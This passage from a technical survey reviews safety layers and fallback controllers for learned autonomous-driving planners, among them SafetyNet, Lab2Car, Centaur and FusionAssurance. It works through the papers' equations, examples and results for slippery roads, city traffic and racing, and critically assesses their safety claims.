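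The high-assurance controller has models for several surfaces, such as dry, wet, snowy and icy roads. If either test fails on a surface that the perception system does not recognise as one of these, the controller replaces its model with one learned from the last few seconds of driving. The learning software fits the coefficients of a linear model to measurements of wheel speed and car speed. It runs continuously so that a model is ready when the controller has to switch.

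Mao and colleagues assume that the car's sensors identify the road surface correctly, which is a weakness on black ice. If perception mistakes the ice for a wet road, the high-assurance controller may take over, but under the rules as written, it cannot replace the vehicle model. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception, where such mistakes begin.

Learning also takes time. In the snow test, it used two seconds of data, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 30 m, most of the 38 m it needs to stop on ice. The result is still rough. The theory guarantees with 70% confidence that the learned matrix differs from the true one by at most 0.9. Two of the four coefficients learned on snow, 0.24 and −0.52, are smaller than that in magnitude, so even their signs are uncertain. The L1 controller has to compensate for the remaining error.

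### Simulated grass and snow

Mao and colleagues tested the high-assurance controller in a simulation of AutoRally, a research truck at one-fifth scale. In the first test, the truck drove across grass with a target speed of 15 m/s and a slip boundary of 5 m/s. With L1 control, it tracked the target and stayed below the boundary. With the same controller minus the adaptive correction, it lost control. (The filter coefficients printed in the paper would make the filter's output grow without limit. They presumably lack a minus sign.)

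In the second test, the truck drove from dirt over grass onto snow, for which it had no model. Seven metres before the snow, the target speed dropped from 10 to 1 m/s. After two seconds on the snow, the controller switched to the learned model and raised the target to 3.9 m/s. Slip stayed below its boundary throughout. An L1 controller that kept its old model failed on the snow, which suggests that fast compensation alone cannot make up for a badly wrong model.

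The test was easier than one on an unexpected patch of ice would be, because the truck detected the snow in advance and had begun to slow down. The slip boundary on snow was also loose. At 2.7 m/s, it allowed the wheels to turn 69% slower than the truck's target speed.

Both tests concern only speed. The vehicle drove straight on flat ground, and the controller received its target speeds instead of working out which speeds were safe. Neither test included a learned driver, so they provide no evidence about how well the monitor would take control from one. *Neural L1 Adaptive Control of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2024), for example, applies the same technique to steering, and Mao and colleagues list combining steering and speed control as future work.

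### Tubes that adaptation makes narrower

To protect a planned trajectory, L1 control needs a bound on how far the car can stray from it. Lakshmanan, Gahlawat and Hovakimyan (2020), in *Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, obtain one with contraction theory, which studies systems whose trajectories converge. They design a feedback controller that, without disturbances, satisfies

$$\|x^*(t)-x(t)\|\le Re^{-\lambda t}\,\|x^*(0)-x(0)\|$$

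for every trajectory $x^*$ that the model can follow. The gap shrinks at the rate $\lambda$, and $R$ allows for some growth at the start. Contraction theory extends this kind of calculation from linear to nonlinear models, and the result works with any planner that produces feasible trajectories.

L1 control then removes most of the disturbance. Suppose that feedback shrinks a sideways error at a rate of 1 per second, while a disturbance pushes the car sideways at up to 0.3 m/s. With feedback alone, the tube needs a half-width of 0.3 m. Adding L1 control with a perfect disturbance estimate and a filter bandwidth of 10 radians per second keeps the car within 0.05 m of its trajectory for any disturbance within that bound. Doubling the bandwidth reduces this to about 0.03 m.

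The designer can't increase the bandwidth indefinitely, because the correction would become too aggressive for the system to stay robust. The rest of the tube's width depends on how fast the estimate adapts. This part is inversely proportional to the square root of the adaptation rate, so halving it requires quadrupling the rate, and the onboard computer limits how high the rate can go.

Lakshmanan and colleagues tested the method on two small mathematical systems rather than a car. In one, the guaranteed radius is about 0.041, and the actual error stayed below 0.02. In the other, the contraction controller alone hit an obstacle that the combination avoided.

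The theorem assumes known bounds on the disturbance and its rate of change. It also assumes that the disturbance acts through the same channel as the command and that the command always has its expected effect. A steady crosswind may nearly satisfy these assumptions, but ice doesn't, because it limits how much force any steering or braking command can produce.

The tube also doesn't protect the vehicle if the trajectory itself is unsafe. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Matni, 2025) pairs a form of L1 control with an imitation method designed to resist the policy's own compounding errors. The aim is to certify the whole chain from learned policy to controller.

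### Correct the plan first, then reject disturbances

CaRT, the two-stage design for robots and spacecraft, does correct unsafe trajectories. Its first filter solves the problem

$$\min_u\;\|u-u_\ell\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(u-\bar u)^\top e\le0.$$

Here $u_\ell$ is the learned command, $\bar u$ is a command known to be safe, and $e$ is the difference between the vehicle's velocity and a safe velocity that points away from obstacles. If the learned command exceeds the limit in the direction of $e$, the filter removes only the excess. A formula gives the filtered command directly, so the vehicle does not have to run an optimiser. The second filter is based on contraction theory.

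Tsukamoto and colleagues show why a safety filter alone handles large disturbances poorly. Its corrections grow steeply near an obstacle, and a vehicle that updates its commands only every 0.1 s can overshoot. In one simulation, this overshoot violated the safety constraint. Updating every 0.01 s restored safety, but the filter's corrections were so large that the vehicle took longer to reach its target.

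With both filters, ten simulated spacecraft reached their targets safely in all 50 runs, using about 4.6 times the control effort of the optimal solution. In another test, where six spacecraft flew among obstacles under a large disturbance, CaRT used about a fifth of the effort of the method that handles tracking and safety in a single calculation.

The guarantee under random disturbances is weaker than these results suggest. It comes from Markov's inequality, which says that the probability of the error exceeding a margin is at most the average error divided by that margin. If the average tracking error is 0.1 m and the margin is 0.5 m, the chance of exceeding the margin at a given moment can be as high as 20%. Lowering this limit to 1% would take a margin of 10 m, wider than most roads. The true risk may be far smaller, but the theorem does not establish that. Unlike these spacecraft, a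 car cannot push itself sideways, so the method would have to treat that restriction as a further disturbance.

### Fallback controllers checked by theorem proving

*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) uses a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to derive a test for each driving command. If every command passes, a simple model of the car can always reach its next waypoint within the permitted speed range. The prover runs beforehand, so the car only has to evaluate an inequality while driving. The proof describes waypoints relative to the car and does not include track edges, so a second test computes every position the car could reach within a short time and checks for overlap with the track edge or an obstacle.

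If only the waypoint test fails, the learned controller keeps driving while the monitor stores states from which the car could recover. If the collision test fails, a predictive controller steers the car towards the most recent of these states. This avoids needless interventions. On a simulated L-shaped racetrack, the waypoint test raised several alarms even though the car was close to the centreline, partly because its simple model leaves out wheel slip and the steering that corrects a skid.

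The learned controller was a neural network trained to imitate a conventional steering controller. It drove well on the L-shaped track but ran off two others, whose bends had curvatures missing from its training data. With the monitor and the fallback, the car stayed on both. It also passed three moving obstacles without a collision, and the fallback took over briefly near the first.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their system finds recovery states by sampling and could miss one, so recursive feasibility is not guaranteed. They also assume the vehicle model is nearly accurate. The verification tool they use can generate a test that compares the car's actual motion with the model, which could reveal a loss of grip, but they did not include this test in their experiments.

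Genin, Dietrich and colleagues (2023), in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, adapted a formally verified method from aircraft to a one-fifth-scale car. Their fallback takes over only when a restricted set of actions can still guarantee that the car avoids a collision. It allows for uncertainty in how the car and the obstacles move, which in principle excludes collisions. In difficult simulations it significantly reduced collisions but did not eliminate them, possibly because some conditions fell outside the proof's assumptions.

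### Preparing for ice before the car reaches it

A controller may detect a loss of grip too late for any fallback to work. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019) demonstrated this with an automated Volkswagen GTI. An ordinary predictive controller that assumed snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, turned onto polished ice and lost control, and by then no manoeuvre could have kept the car safe. The contingency version drove the same turn while keeping a second trajectory, planned for a coefficient of 0.10, within the road edges. The car still drifted 20 cm past the edge as it left the turn. On a snowy road without ice, the contingency version also deviated slightly from the lane centre, which turned out to be unnecessary.

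*SCRAMPPI* (2026) applies a similar idea to hidden ice patches in simulation. The planner keeps a route open to the shoulder, where the grip is known, and takes it after the car slips. In the paper's example, the other planners crashed or could not reach the shoulder. The target speed was 4.5 m/s, just below the 4.6 m/s limit for the bend on ice, so the planner did not have to handle a car that was already going much too fast.

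A vision-language model can also adjust a predictive controller's limits to suit the car's surroundings, as in *VLM-CASE* (2026). On snow, the adaptive version completed all 18 runs, while two versions with fixed limits each completed 6 and left the lane at all but the lowest speeds. The adaptive version's average distance from the lane centre was larger, at 0.20 m against about 0.05 m, but only because the fixed versions' failed runs ended before the difficult driving could raise their averages.

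If the road looks normal, the car has to infer friction from its own motion. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) describes a system that feeds these estimates to the planner, so the car changes both its planned trajectory and how it follows that trajectory. A monitor blocks updates when the data do not fit the model, and the system lowers the estimated grip gradually so that the planner's limits do not tighten abruptly. The results come from simulation.

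Recordings from earlier drives could be used to warn a car before it reaches a slippery section. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) estimates friction along a route after the drive, and its estimates were more accurate than those of common methods that run during the drive. Later cars could use a map of these estimates to slow down in advance, although the map would not show ice that had formed since the last recording.

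## A rule-based fallback on San Francisco streets: SafetyNet

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiment in this report to put a learned planner in charge of a car in city traffic. The team, from Level 5, the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, tested the planner in downtown San Francisco with a rule-based safety layer behind it and a human safety driver in the car. The layer runs a list of checks on each planned trajectory, without using a tube or safe set. If a check fails, the layer looks for the most similar trajectory that passes.

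### A planner trained on 300 hours of driving

The planner receives a simplified description of the scene instead of camera images. Perception software and a detailed map supply the positions and past movements of other road users, the lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, and the route. A neural network then outputs two numbers for each future time step: the curvature $k$ of the path and the jerk $j$, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. A simple vehicle model turns them into a trajectory:

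$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\quad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\quad \dot\theta=kv,\quad \dot v=a,\quad \dot a=j.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the car's position, $\theta$ its heading, $v$ its speed and $a$ its acceleration. Under this model, the planned position cannot jump, but the curvature can still change faster than the steering allows.

Vitelli and colleagues trained the planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco and kept another 80 hours for testing. To reduce compounding error, they shifted the car away from its recorded position in some training examples so that the planner learned to steer back. As a side effect, the planner sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights.

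More training data reduced the planner's error, but with diminishing returns. The average error of the planned position four seconds ahead was 2.52 m after training on 5 hours of data, 1.22 m after 150 hours and 1.18 m after 300. The kind of data can matter more than the amount. *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) describes an early version of the planner that drove off the road in turns until the team added recordings of turning.

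### What the layer checks

The layer checks that acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering rate stay within set limits. It also rejects any trajectory that runs a stop sign or a red light, takes another driver's right of way or leaves the drivable surface. Finally, it compares the car's planned positions with the positions a separate module predicts for other road users, and rejects the trajectory if they overlap or if the car would follow another vehicle too closely.

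Vitelli and colleagues usually set the acceleration and jerk limits for comfort, below what the car can physically do, so a rejected trajectory is not always dangerous.

### Choosing the nearest trajectory that passes

To replace a rejected trajectory, the layer generates candidates that follow the lane. Some hold a steady speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some are emergency stops. The layer runs the same checks on all of them and picks

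$$\tau=\arg\min_{\tau^i}\|\bar\tau-\tau^i\|_2,$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the planner's trajectory and the $\tau^i$ are the candidates that passed.

Suppose the car approaches a red light at 10 m/s with the stop line 25 m ahead, and the planner proposes to keep going. Its planned positions over the next four seconds are 10, 20, 30 and 40 m ahead. A candidate that brakes at 2 m/s² reaches 9, 16, 21 and 24 m and then stops at the line. One that brakes at 4 m/s² reaches 8, 12, 12.5 and 12.5 m. If the distance between trajectories counts only positions, the gentler stop is √(1² + 4² + 9² + 16²) ≈ 18.8 m from the proposal and the harder one is 33.6 m from it, so the layer picks the gentler stop.

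The rule preserves as much of the original plan as it can, but it tends to pick a candidate that barely passes the checks. This is harmless if the checks include enough margin. Without that margin, the car has little room to spare if a prediction is slightly wrong.

Vitelli and colleagues do not explain what the car does if no candidate passes. The emergency stops make this unlikely but can't exclude it. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so if a van pulls out and stops 8 m ahead, even an emergency stop fails the collision check. When no new candidate passes, Pek and Althoff's layer uses the escape it verified in an earlier cycle.

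*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design with an explicit last resort, in which the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s² without any check. Braking lowers the impact speed even when it can't prevent the crash, but on a bend a straight line leads out of the lane. The layer looks for collisions two seconds ahead. At this deceleration, the car can stop in time for a stationary obstacle from up to 32 m/s, but with half the grip it can do so only from up to 16 m/s. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of last resorts for robots in general. The robot tries a pre-verified stop, then reverses to the last position where it had an acceptable option, then searches again with more candidates, and finally asks for a human operator.

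### The 95% reduction

Vitelli and colleagues measured the layer's effect by running the planner in simulation on the test recordings, 25 seconds at a time. Other road users followed their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Planner alone | With the layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
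| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Much slower than the human driver, and behind | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |
| More than 10 m from the route | 0 | 0 | – |

The planner alone had a collision about every 11 miles, but a "collision" is not necessarily a crash, because the term includes coming within 5 cm of another road user, an obstacle or the road boundary. Leaving the road therefore also counts, and the paper gives no separate rate for it. The last row of the table does not provide one, since 10 m is almost the width of three lanes.

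Even so, one of the main reasons the layer intervened was that the planned path left the drivable surface, mostly because the planner cut corners. Other common reasons were predicted contact with road users, too small a gap, abrupt steering and contact with stationary obstacles. The planner also tended to treat large vehicles as if they were ordinary-sized, and in one example the layer stopped it from hitting a bus.

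With the layer on, the collision rate was close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, so most of the safety in this simulation came from the layer rather than the planner's quality. Vitelli and colleagues do not state the simulated mileage, but if the 80 hours averaged 15 miles per hour, 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles would be five or six collisions. With so few, the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

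### What the road drives added

The system drove more than 150 miles through downtown San Francisco, where the learned planner merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The safety layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. Pek and Althoff's layer would have rejected a human driver's inputs at most 1.64% of the time, though with different checks and on an easier route. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting this kind of figure alongside every collision rate, because a robot can be safe but useless if it constantly stops.

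The drives showed that the planner and the layer work together with real sensors in real traffic, but they could not confirm the 95% reduction. At the simulated rate of one collision every 217 miles, a car would have an even chance of covering 150 miles without one, and the safety drivers could also take over. Niendorf and Agon report that Woven Planet was confident enough to make the learned planner the default on its test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto.

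### Why this is not a guarantee

The layer ensures at most that the trajectory the car follows has passed the checks, though Vitelli and colleagues write that it guarantees safety and legality. This assurance can be strong for fixed features such as a red light, where the car needs only the right map and the state of the light. For moving road users, it is only as reliable as the prediction module.

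In one simulated failure, the planner's trajectory brought the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. The trajectory passed every check because the layer had no rule about distance from lane boundaries. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the replacement trajectory could not keep a comfortable gap. Each trajectory passed when the layer checked it, but the design lacks recursive feasibility, the guarantee that a feasible trajectory now will leave another one available at the next step.

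The size of the reduction also depends on how engineers build and test the layer. For *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan* (2022), Pini, Perone and colleagues at the same company wrote their own version of the layer without access to the original code. Over about 580 simulated miles, it reduced contacts from 71 to 42 per 1,000 miles, or from about 41 events to 24. Uncomfortable braking, which had fallen by 92% in the original test, rose from 45 to 284 events per 1,000 miles. The number of times the car drove much slower than the human driver rose from 85 to 737 per 1,000 miles. Part of the difference from the original results may be due to their definition of a contact, which does not mention road boundaries, where a check against a map should work best. The planner and the simulator also differed.

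Le Large and colleagues examined every collision that their safety layer failed to prevent. The layer checks one rule-based and one learned planner, and assumes that other road users keep their current speed and direction. In 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a public driving benchmark, the car caused 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it.

| Cause of the remaining collision | Number |
|---|---|
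| Scenario began in or just before an unavoidable collision | 5 |
| False or unstable detection that the simulator treated as real | 5 |
| Wrong prediction or perception noise | 4 |
| Other road user at fault, but the benchmark blamed the car | 2 |

By this count, only four of the 16 were failures of the driving software. A stricter rule in the same layer would not necessarily have prevented them, because the layer had wrong information about where other road users were or would be.

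### The same rule on a racetrack

*Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers* (Ögretmen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the nearest-trajectory rule without prediction. A simulated race car tries to overtake an opponent that moves sideways to block it. A network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the car's target sideways position and speed for 2.5 seconds ahead, and a smooth curve connects the car's current state to that target.

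If the resulting trajectory leaves the track, turns too tightly or needs more grip than the tyres have, the safety layer generates 800 alternatives from 20 sideways positions and 40 speeds. Among the feasible ones, it picks the one that minimises

$$\int_0^T\big(s_{\text{RL}}-s\big)^2+\big(n_{\text{RL}}-n\big)^2\,dt,$$

where $s$ is the distance along the track, $n$ the sideways offset, and the subscript marks the learned trajectory.

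With exact measurements, the learned planner never produced an infeasible trajectory. Adding noise to the opponent's measured speed created situations absent from the planner's training, and about 15% of runs then ended because of an infeasible trajectory, a failure that the safety layer eliminated. The remaining failures were collisions with the opponent, which the layer doesn't check for and so cannot prevent.

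A collision check would need to predict the opponent's motion, but this opponent reacts to whatever the car does. The learned planner exploits the reaction by swerving to one side, drawing the opponent across, and passing on the other. Against the most aggressive opponent, it succeeded from up to 92% of the starting positions, compared with at most 30% for a conventional planner that relied on predictions. A check based on the same predictions might reject the manoeuvre that makes overtaking possible. City driving has milder versions of this problem, for example when a car merges into a gap that will open only if another driver makes room.

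### The case against fixed rules

A rule-based fallback doesn't improve with more data, so Pini and colleagues argue that it limits the planner's performance. They instead use a network that outputs several trajectories with probabilities, and the car picks a likely one that avoids or at least delays predicted collisions. In their simulation, the car had 44 contacts per 1,000 miles with this method, about as many as with the fallback layer, but it drove much slower than the human 133 times instead of 737.

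Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, repeat the objection and add that such layers take a lot of manual engineering and make the car too cautious. They propose test-time training, which adjusts the planner's network while the car drives. Their planner scores 8,192 possible trajectories. Centaur takes 100 of these, sorts them into five groups from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. The groups' shares of the total, $p_1$ to $p_5$, give the entropy

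$$H=-\sum_{a=1}^{5}p_a\ln p_a,$$

which is high when the planner is undecided. Shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.26. If one group has 0.9 and the others split the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.46. Before each decision, Centaur changes the network slightly in the direction that would have reduced the entropy over the previous four frames. This tends to lower the score of a trajectory that looks good by itself but belongs to a group of poor ones.

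The table compares the methods on NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded driving mentioned earlier. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Measure | Planner alone | Fixed fallback | Centaur | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 97.8 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Progress | 86.5 | 10.4 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| Overall score | 90.3 | 65.3 | 92.6 | 94.8 |

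The fallback was slightly safer than Centaur and lost only because the car barely moved. But this fallback is much cruder than SafetyNet's. When the planner seems uncertain, the fallback substitutes the nearest of 20 fixed trajectories without checking any of them against the scene.

The fallback's average progress of 10.4, down from 86.5, is also hard to explain. The paper's detection rates imply that the uncertainty measure flags about 32% of frames. Replacing the plan in only those frames could not lower the average that far, because the other frames would still contribute at least 54 points. Either the fallback ran on nearly every frame, or the average covers only the frames in which it ran. The comparison shows little beyond the expected result that stopping almost everywhere scores badly.

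Centaur's own improvement is more convincing. It raised the overall score on 229 difficult frames from 56.5 to 74.1, and the score on exit ramps from 37.7 to 61.4. But on the 11 frames that required yielding, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3.

However, Centaur can't reject a trajectory. Training during the drive makes the planner more confident in the choice it already favours, which helps only if that choice is right, and Sima and colleagues show a case where the planner was still confidently wrong after the update. Engineers also can't test the exact network in advance, because it changes during the drive. A closely related version took about 312 ms per decision, compared with 256 ms for the fallback, although part of the work could run in parallel. The benchmark scored separate four-second plans, so the effect over a whole drive is unknown.

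Developers can also keep the checks and improve the alternatives. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that removes unsafe candidate trajectories, then lets a learned model choose among the rest. The system keeps a candidate only if the car could still avoid a collision after driving the first part of it, under assumptions about how others behave. More data can then improve every choice the car makes, although engineers still design the candidates by hand. The system drove in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) uses an optimiser to generate the safe trajectory, even though the result may be less like human driving.

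In Mosaic, each planner serves as the other's fallback. At least one of the two proposals failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so the car seldom had to make an emergency stop. On 80 unusual scenarios, the combination scored 54.1 out of 100, compared with 44.1 for the better planner alone. In scenarios with crashed cars on the road, each planner scored zero alone, while the combination scored 29.8. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) also reports that the strongest recent planners on nuPlan combine learning with rule-based selection or refinement.

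## Rebuilding the planner's trajectory before driving it: Lab2Car

Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lab2Car* that SafetyNet's replacement trajectories all follow a lane, so they are little use in front of a casino entrance, where cars park irregularly and passengers walk between them. They propose computing a new trajectory instead of choosing one from a list. They work at Motional, a self-driving company, and Hu (2025) describes in *Technical Speaking* how the company moved from rule-based to learned planning. Lab2Car uses the planner's output as a sketch, a rough indication of where the car should go that may be jerky, undrivable or unsafe.

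The sketch can come from any planner that outputs a path, with or without times. Heim and colleagues tested two such planners on real cars. Urban Driver is a neural network that imitates human drivers and outputs a trajectory for the next eight seconds. A* is a conventional search algorithm that finds a path around stationary obstacles but ignores everything that moves and does not plan speeds.

### From a sketch to a corridor

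Lab2Car first fits a smooth curve to the points of the sketch. It then locates every obstacle by its progress $p$ along the curve and its sideways offset $n$ from the curve, positive to the left. For each moment of the plan, Lab2Car calculates how far the car may move to either side and how far along the curve it may be.

The software finds the road edges by searching a map at right angles to the curve, in both directions, until it reaches ground where the car cannot drive. It places other road users at their predicted positions at that moment. A cyclist to the right of the curve limits how far right the car can go, so the sketch determines which side the car passes on. An optimiser then fits smooth left and right boundaries that leave as much room as the obstacles allow.

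Road users within 4 m of the curve narrow this corridor. If one is less than 2 m from the curve, the software assumes the car cannot safely drive around it and limits the car's progress instead, so the car has to wait or follow. The software also stops the car before any point where the corridor between the road edges is less than 2 m wide.

Model predictive control (MPC) then computes a drivable trajectory inside the corridor. For the car's front left corner, the condition is approximately

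$$n+\tfrac{W}{2}+L_F\sin\omega\le\gamma_{\text{left}}(p+L_F\cos\omega),$$

where $W$ is the car's width, $L_F$ the distance from its reference point to the front, $\omega$ its heading relative to the curve and $\gamma_{\text{left}}$ the left boundary. The other corners have similar conditions. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out $n$, presumably by mistake.)

### A sketch that crosses the road edge

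Suppose the sketch drifts to the right on a street 7 m wide until it runs 0.4 m inside the road edge. A car 1.9 m wide that followed it exactly would extend 0.55 m over the edge. The software finds the road edges 0.4 m to the right of the sketch and 6.6 m to the left, so the car has plenty of room to move left. MPC keeps the centre of the car at least 0.55 m to the left of the sketch at that point and plans a smooth path away from the sketch and back.

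The result is different if the sketch itself crosses the edge, say 40 m ahead. The corridor then has no width at the crossing, so the software prevents the car from going further. At 10 m/s, the car can stop in time by braking at 1.25 m/s². Because the corridor follows the sketch rather than the road, the car can't drive on until the planner supplies a better sketch.

If the sketch suddenly leaves the road 8 m ahead, the car is too close to stop, because braking at 5 m/s² takes 10 m. No trajectory then satisfies the limit, and "Lab2Car" does not describe a fallback for this case.

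### A sketch with an unsafe intention

A sketch that is drivable and stays on the road can still rely on a risky decision. Suppose the car is 5 m long and travels at 10 m/s, and the prediction module forecasts that a van will block the stretch from 20 to 26 m ahead between three and five seconds from now. The planner's sketch has the car accelerate slightly, so that its rear is 27 m ahead after three seconds, just past the van's path.

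Lab2Car has two settings for such conflicts. With "stay-behind", the car always waits for road users who will cross its path. The front of the car must stay short of the 20 m mark until the van has passed, which requires braking at no more than 2.5 m/s². This setting overrides the planner's decision.

With "stay-ahead", the car waits only if the planner's sketch places it behind the van. In this example the sketch places it in front, so the rear of the car must be beyond 26 m after three seconds. This constraint enforces the planner's decision to go first, so if the van arrives half a second early, the car is still in its way. Heim and colleagues intend this setting for planners that already take other road users into account. They suggest starting with stay-behind and relaxing the constraints as a planner improves.

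### What the optimiser must obey

The vehicle model and the limits on the car's controls are hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy. The limits on progress are also defined this way. Each side of the corridor has a hard boundary and a soft one. Soft boundaries are usually implemented as penalties, so the car can cross them when space is short. Penalties also discourage uncomfortable motion and deviation from the sketch's timing.

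Heim and colleagues' MPC problem penalises a bad final state but has no terminal set, so solving it at one step does not guarantee a solution at the next (recursive feasibility). The constraints make no allowance for tracking errors and rely on a single predicted future for each road user. If a pedestrian does not move as predicted, the next corridor may contain no drivable trajectory.

### Most of the benefit came from the map

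Neither planner's output was smooth enough to drive, even in simulation, so Heim and colleagues could not test the planners without the wrapper. Instead, they compared the full system with reduced versions that only smoothed the sketch or applied only some of the constraints. Each scenario lasted 30 seconds and came from Motional's recorded drives in Las Vegas. The table gives averages per scenario, and "harsh" counts acceleration or braking beyond a comfort limit.

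| Planner and constraints | Front collisions | Off-road events | Harsh events | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver, path only | 0.20 | 0.96 | 2.63 | 193 m |
| Urban Driver, path and speed | 0.06 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 169 m |
| With road edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 164 m |
| With road edges, stay-behind | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.78 | 149 m |
| With road edges, stay-ahead | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 149 m |
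| A*, path only | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 35 m |
| A*, stay-behind | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 27 m |

The second row is the closest to Urban Driver driving by itself. In that row, the car left the road about once per scenario. Adding the road-edge constraints almost eliminated these departures and halved the collisions. Adding the constraints for other road users as well changed the collisions little but almost doubled the number of harsh events. For A*, the stay-behind setting halved the collisions, but the rounded rates correspond to only about eight collisions before and four after in 413 scenarios.

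Even with every constraint on, Urban Driver had a front collision about every 7 km. Some of these probably happened because the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not react. Heim and colleagues excluded rear-end collisions for the same reason, so the results can't show whether the extra braking would cause any.

### A learned planner on the track, a search algorithm on the Strip

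Both planners also drove Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars with a safety driver. On a private track, Heim and colleagues staged eight scenarios in which Urban Driver had to follow another car and nine in which a vehicle cut in. When only the road-edge constraints were active, the safety driver had to take over twice within 264 m because the planner did not stop for the vehicle ahead. Repeating one situation in simulation confirmed that the planner's trajectory would have led to a collision and that the stay-behind setting would have prevented it.

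With the constraints for other road users enabled, the car covered almost 3.2 km without a safety-related takeover. Harsh events were about as frequent per kilometre as before. However, after stopping, the planner repeatedly got stuck and kept producing stationary sketches, which MPC can make safe but not useful. Heim and colleagues did not take Urban Driver onto public roads.

A* completed 17 of its 18 track scenarios, which included overtaking and narrow gaps, and got stuck in the other. It then drove in casino pick-up areas on the Las Vegas Strip, sharing control with a lane-based planner. There were no safety-related takeovers, but A* drove only 641 m in total, so the true rate could still be almost five per kilometre. These drives also provide no evidence about learned planners on public roads, because A* is not one.

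Heim and colleagues recommend comparing each sketch with the trajectory the car drives. Otherwise, a wrapper that works well could hide how often the planner is wrong.

### FusionAssurance and the price of a penalty

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, also pass a neural planner's trajectory through MPC, but other road users appear only as penalties. Their system, FusionAssurance, surrounds each one with a potential field, a cost that rises as the car gets closer:

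$$F_O=\sum_i\frac{K_o}{(\Delta x_i/a_i)^2+(\Delta y_i/b_i)^2}.$$

Here $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta y_i$ are the lengthwise and sideways distances to road user $i$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend on its size, and $K_o$ sets the strength of the field. MPC adds this cost to the cost of deviating from the planner's trajectory. The only hard constraints are the vehicle model and fixed limits on the car's controls and state.

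The optimiser can therefore accept a collision if avoiding it would cost more. Suppose a vehicle 2 m wide stands beside the car's path, with $b$ = 1 m, and the planned path passes 1 m from its centre. A car 1.9 m wide needs 1.95 m. Zhou and colleagues use a tracking weight of 15 and a field strength of 60 in one test. Considering only sideways position, the cost is

$$15\,(y-1)^2+\frac{60}{y^2},$$

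where $y$ is the distance between the two centres. The minimum is at about 1.75 m, so the vehicles still overlap by 0.2 m. Doubling the field strength moves the minimum to 2 m, which leaves a gap of 5 cm. A hard constraint would rule out the overlap at any setting.

FusionAssurance also changes the weights while the car is driving. When the network estimates that the car is at a junction, the field gets stronger and the tracking weight falls. The ratio between them can vary by a factor of nine, so how far the car swerves depends partly on that learned estimate.

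This flexibility helps when the planner gets stuck. At a simulated T-junction, the planner's car and an oncoming car each stayed stopped to let the other pass. With the potential field, the planner's car took a wider turn and drove around the other vehicle.

On 42 routes in the CARLA simulator, adding the field to MPC raised the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, from 82.6 to 90.7 out of 100. Another planner, TransFuser++, scored 90.2. It committed fewer violations, but its average route completion was only 92%, compared with almost 100% for FusionAssurance, so FusionAssurance's narrow lead came from completing more of the routes rather than from driving more safely. FusionAssurance has no term for lane boundaries and its network does not detect static obstacles, so it would not correct a path that leads off the road or into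 a barrier. Zhou and colleagues name both as future work.

### Why designers still use penalties

Hard constraints can leave the optimiser without a solution, so *AutoMPC* (2025), a software tool that generates predictive controllers, uses soft constraints for obstacles and lane boundaries, as Tearle and colleagues did for the track limits in their racing filter. This carries the same risk of an unsafe command. Designers can reduce the risk with a penalty that grows in proportion to the violation. With a large enough weight, this penalty, unlike FusionAssurance's field, normally allows a violation only when the optimiser has no alternative.

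Recent systems use one approach or the other. *Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks* (2025) builds a corridor along the car's predicted progress and turns it into sideways limits, much as Lab2Car does. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* is closer to FusionAssurance because its MPC minimises risk fields based on traffic rules and social norms.

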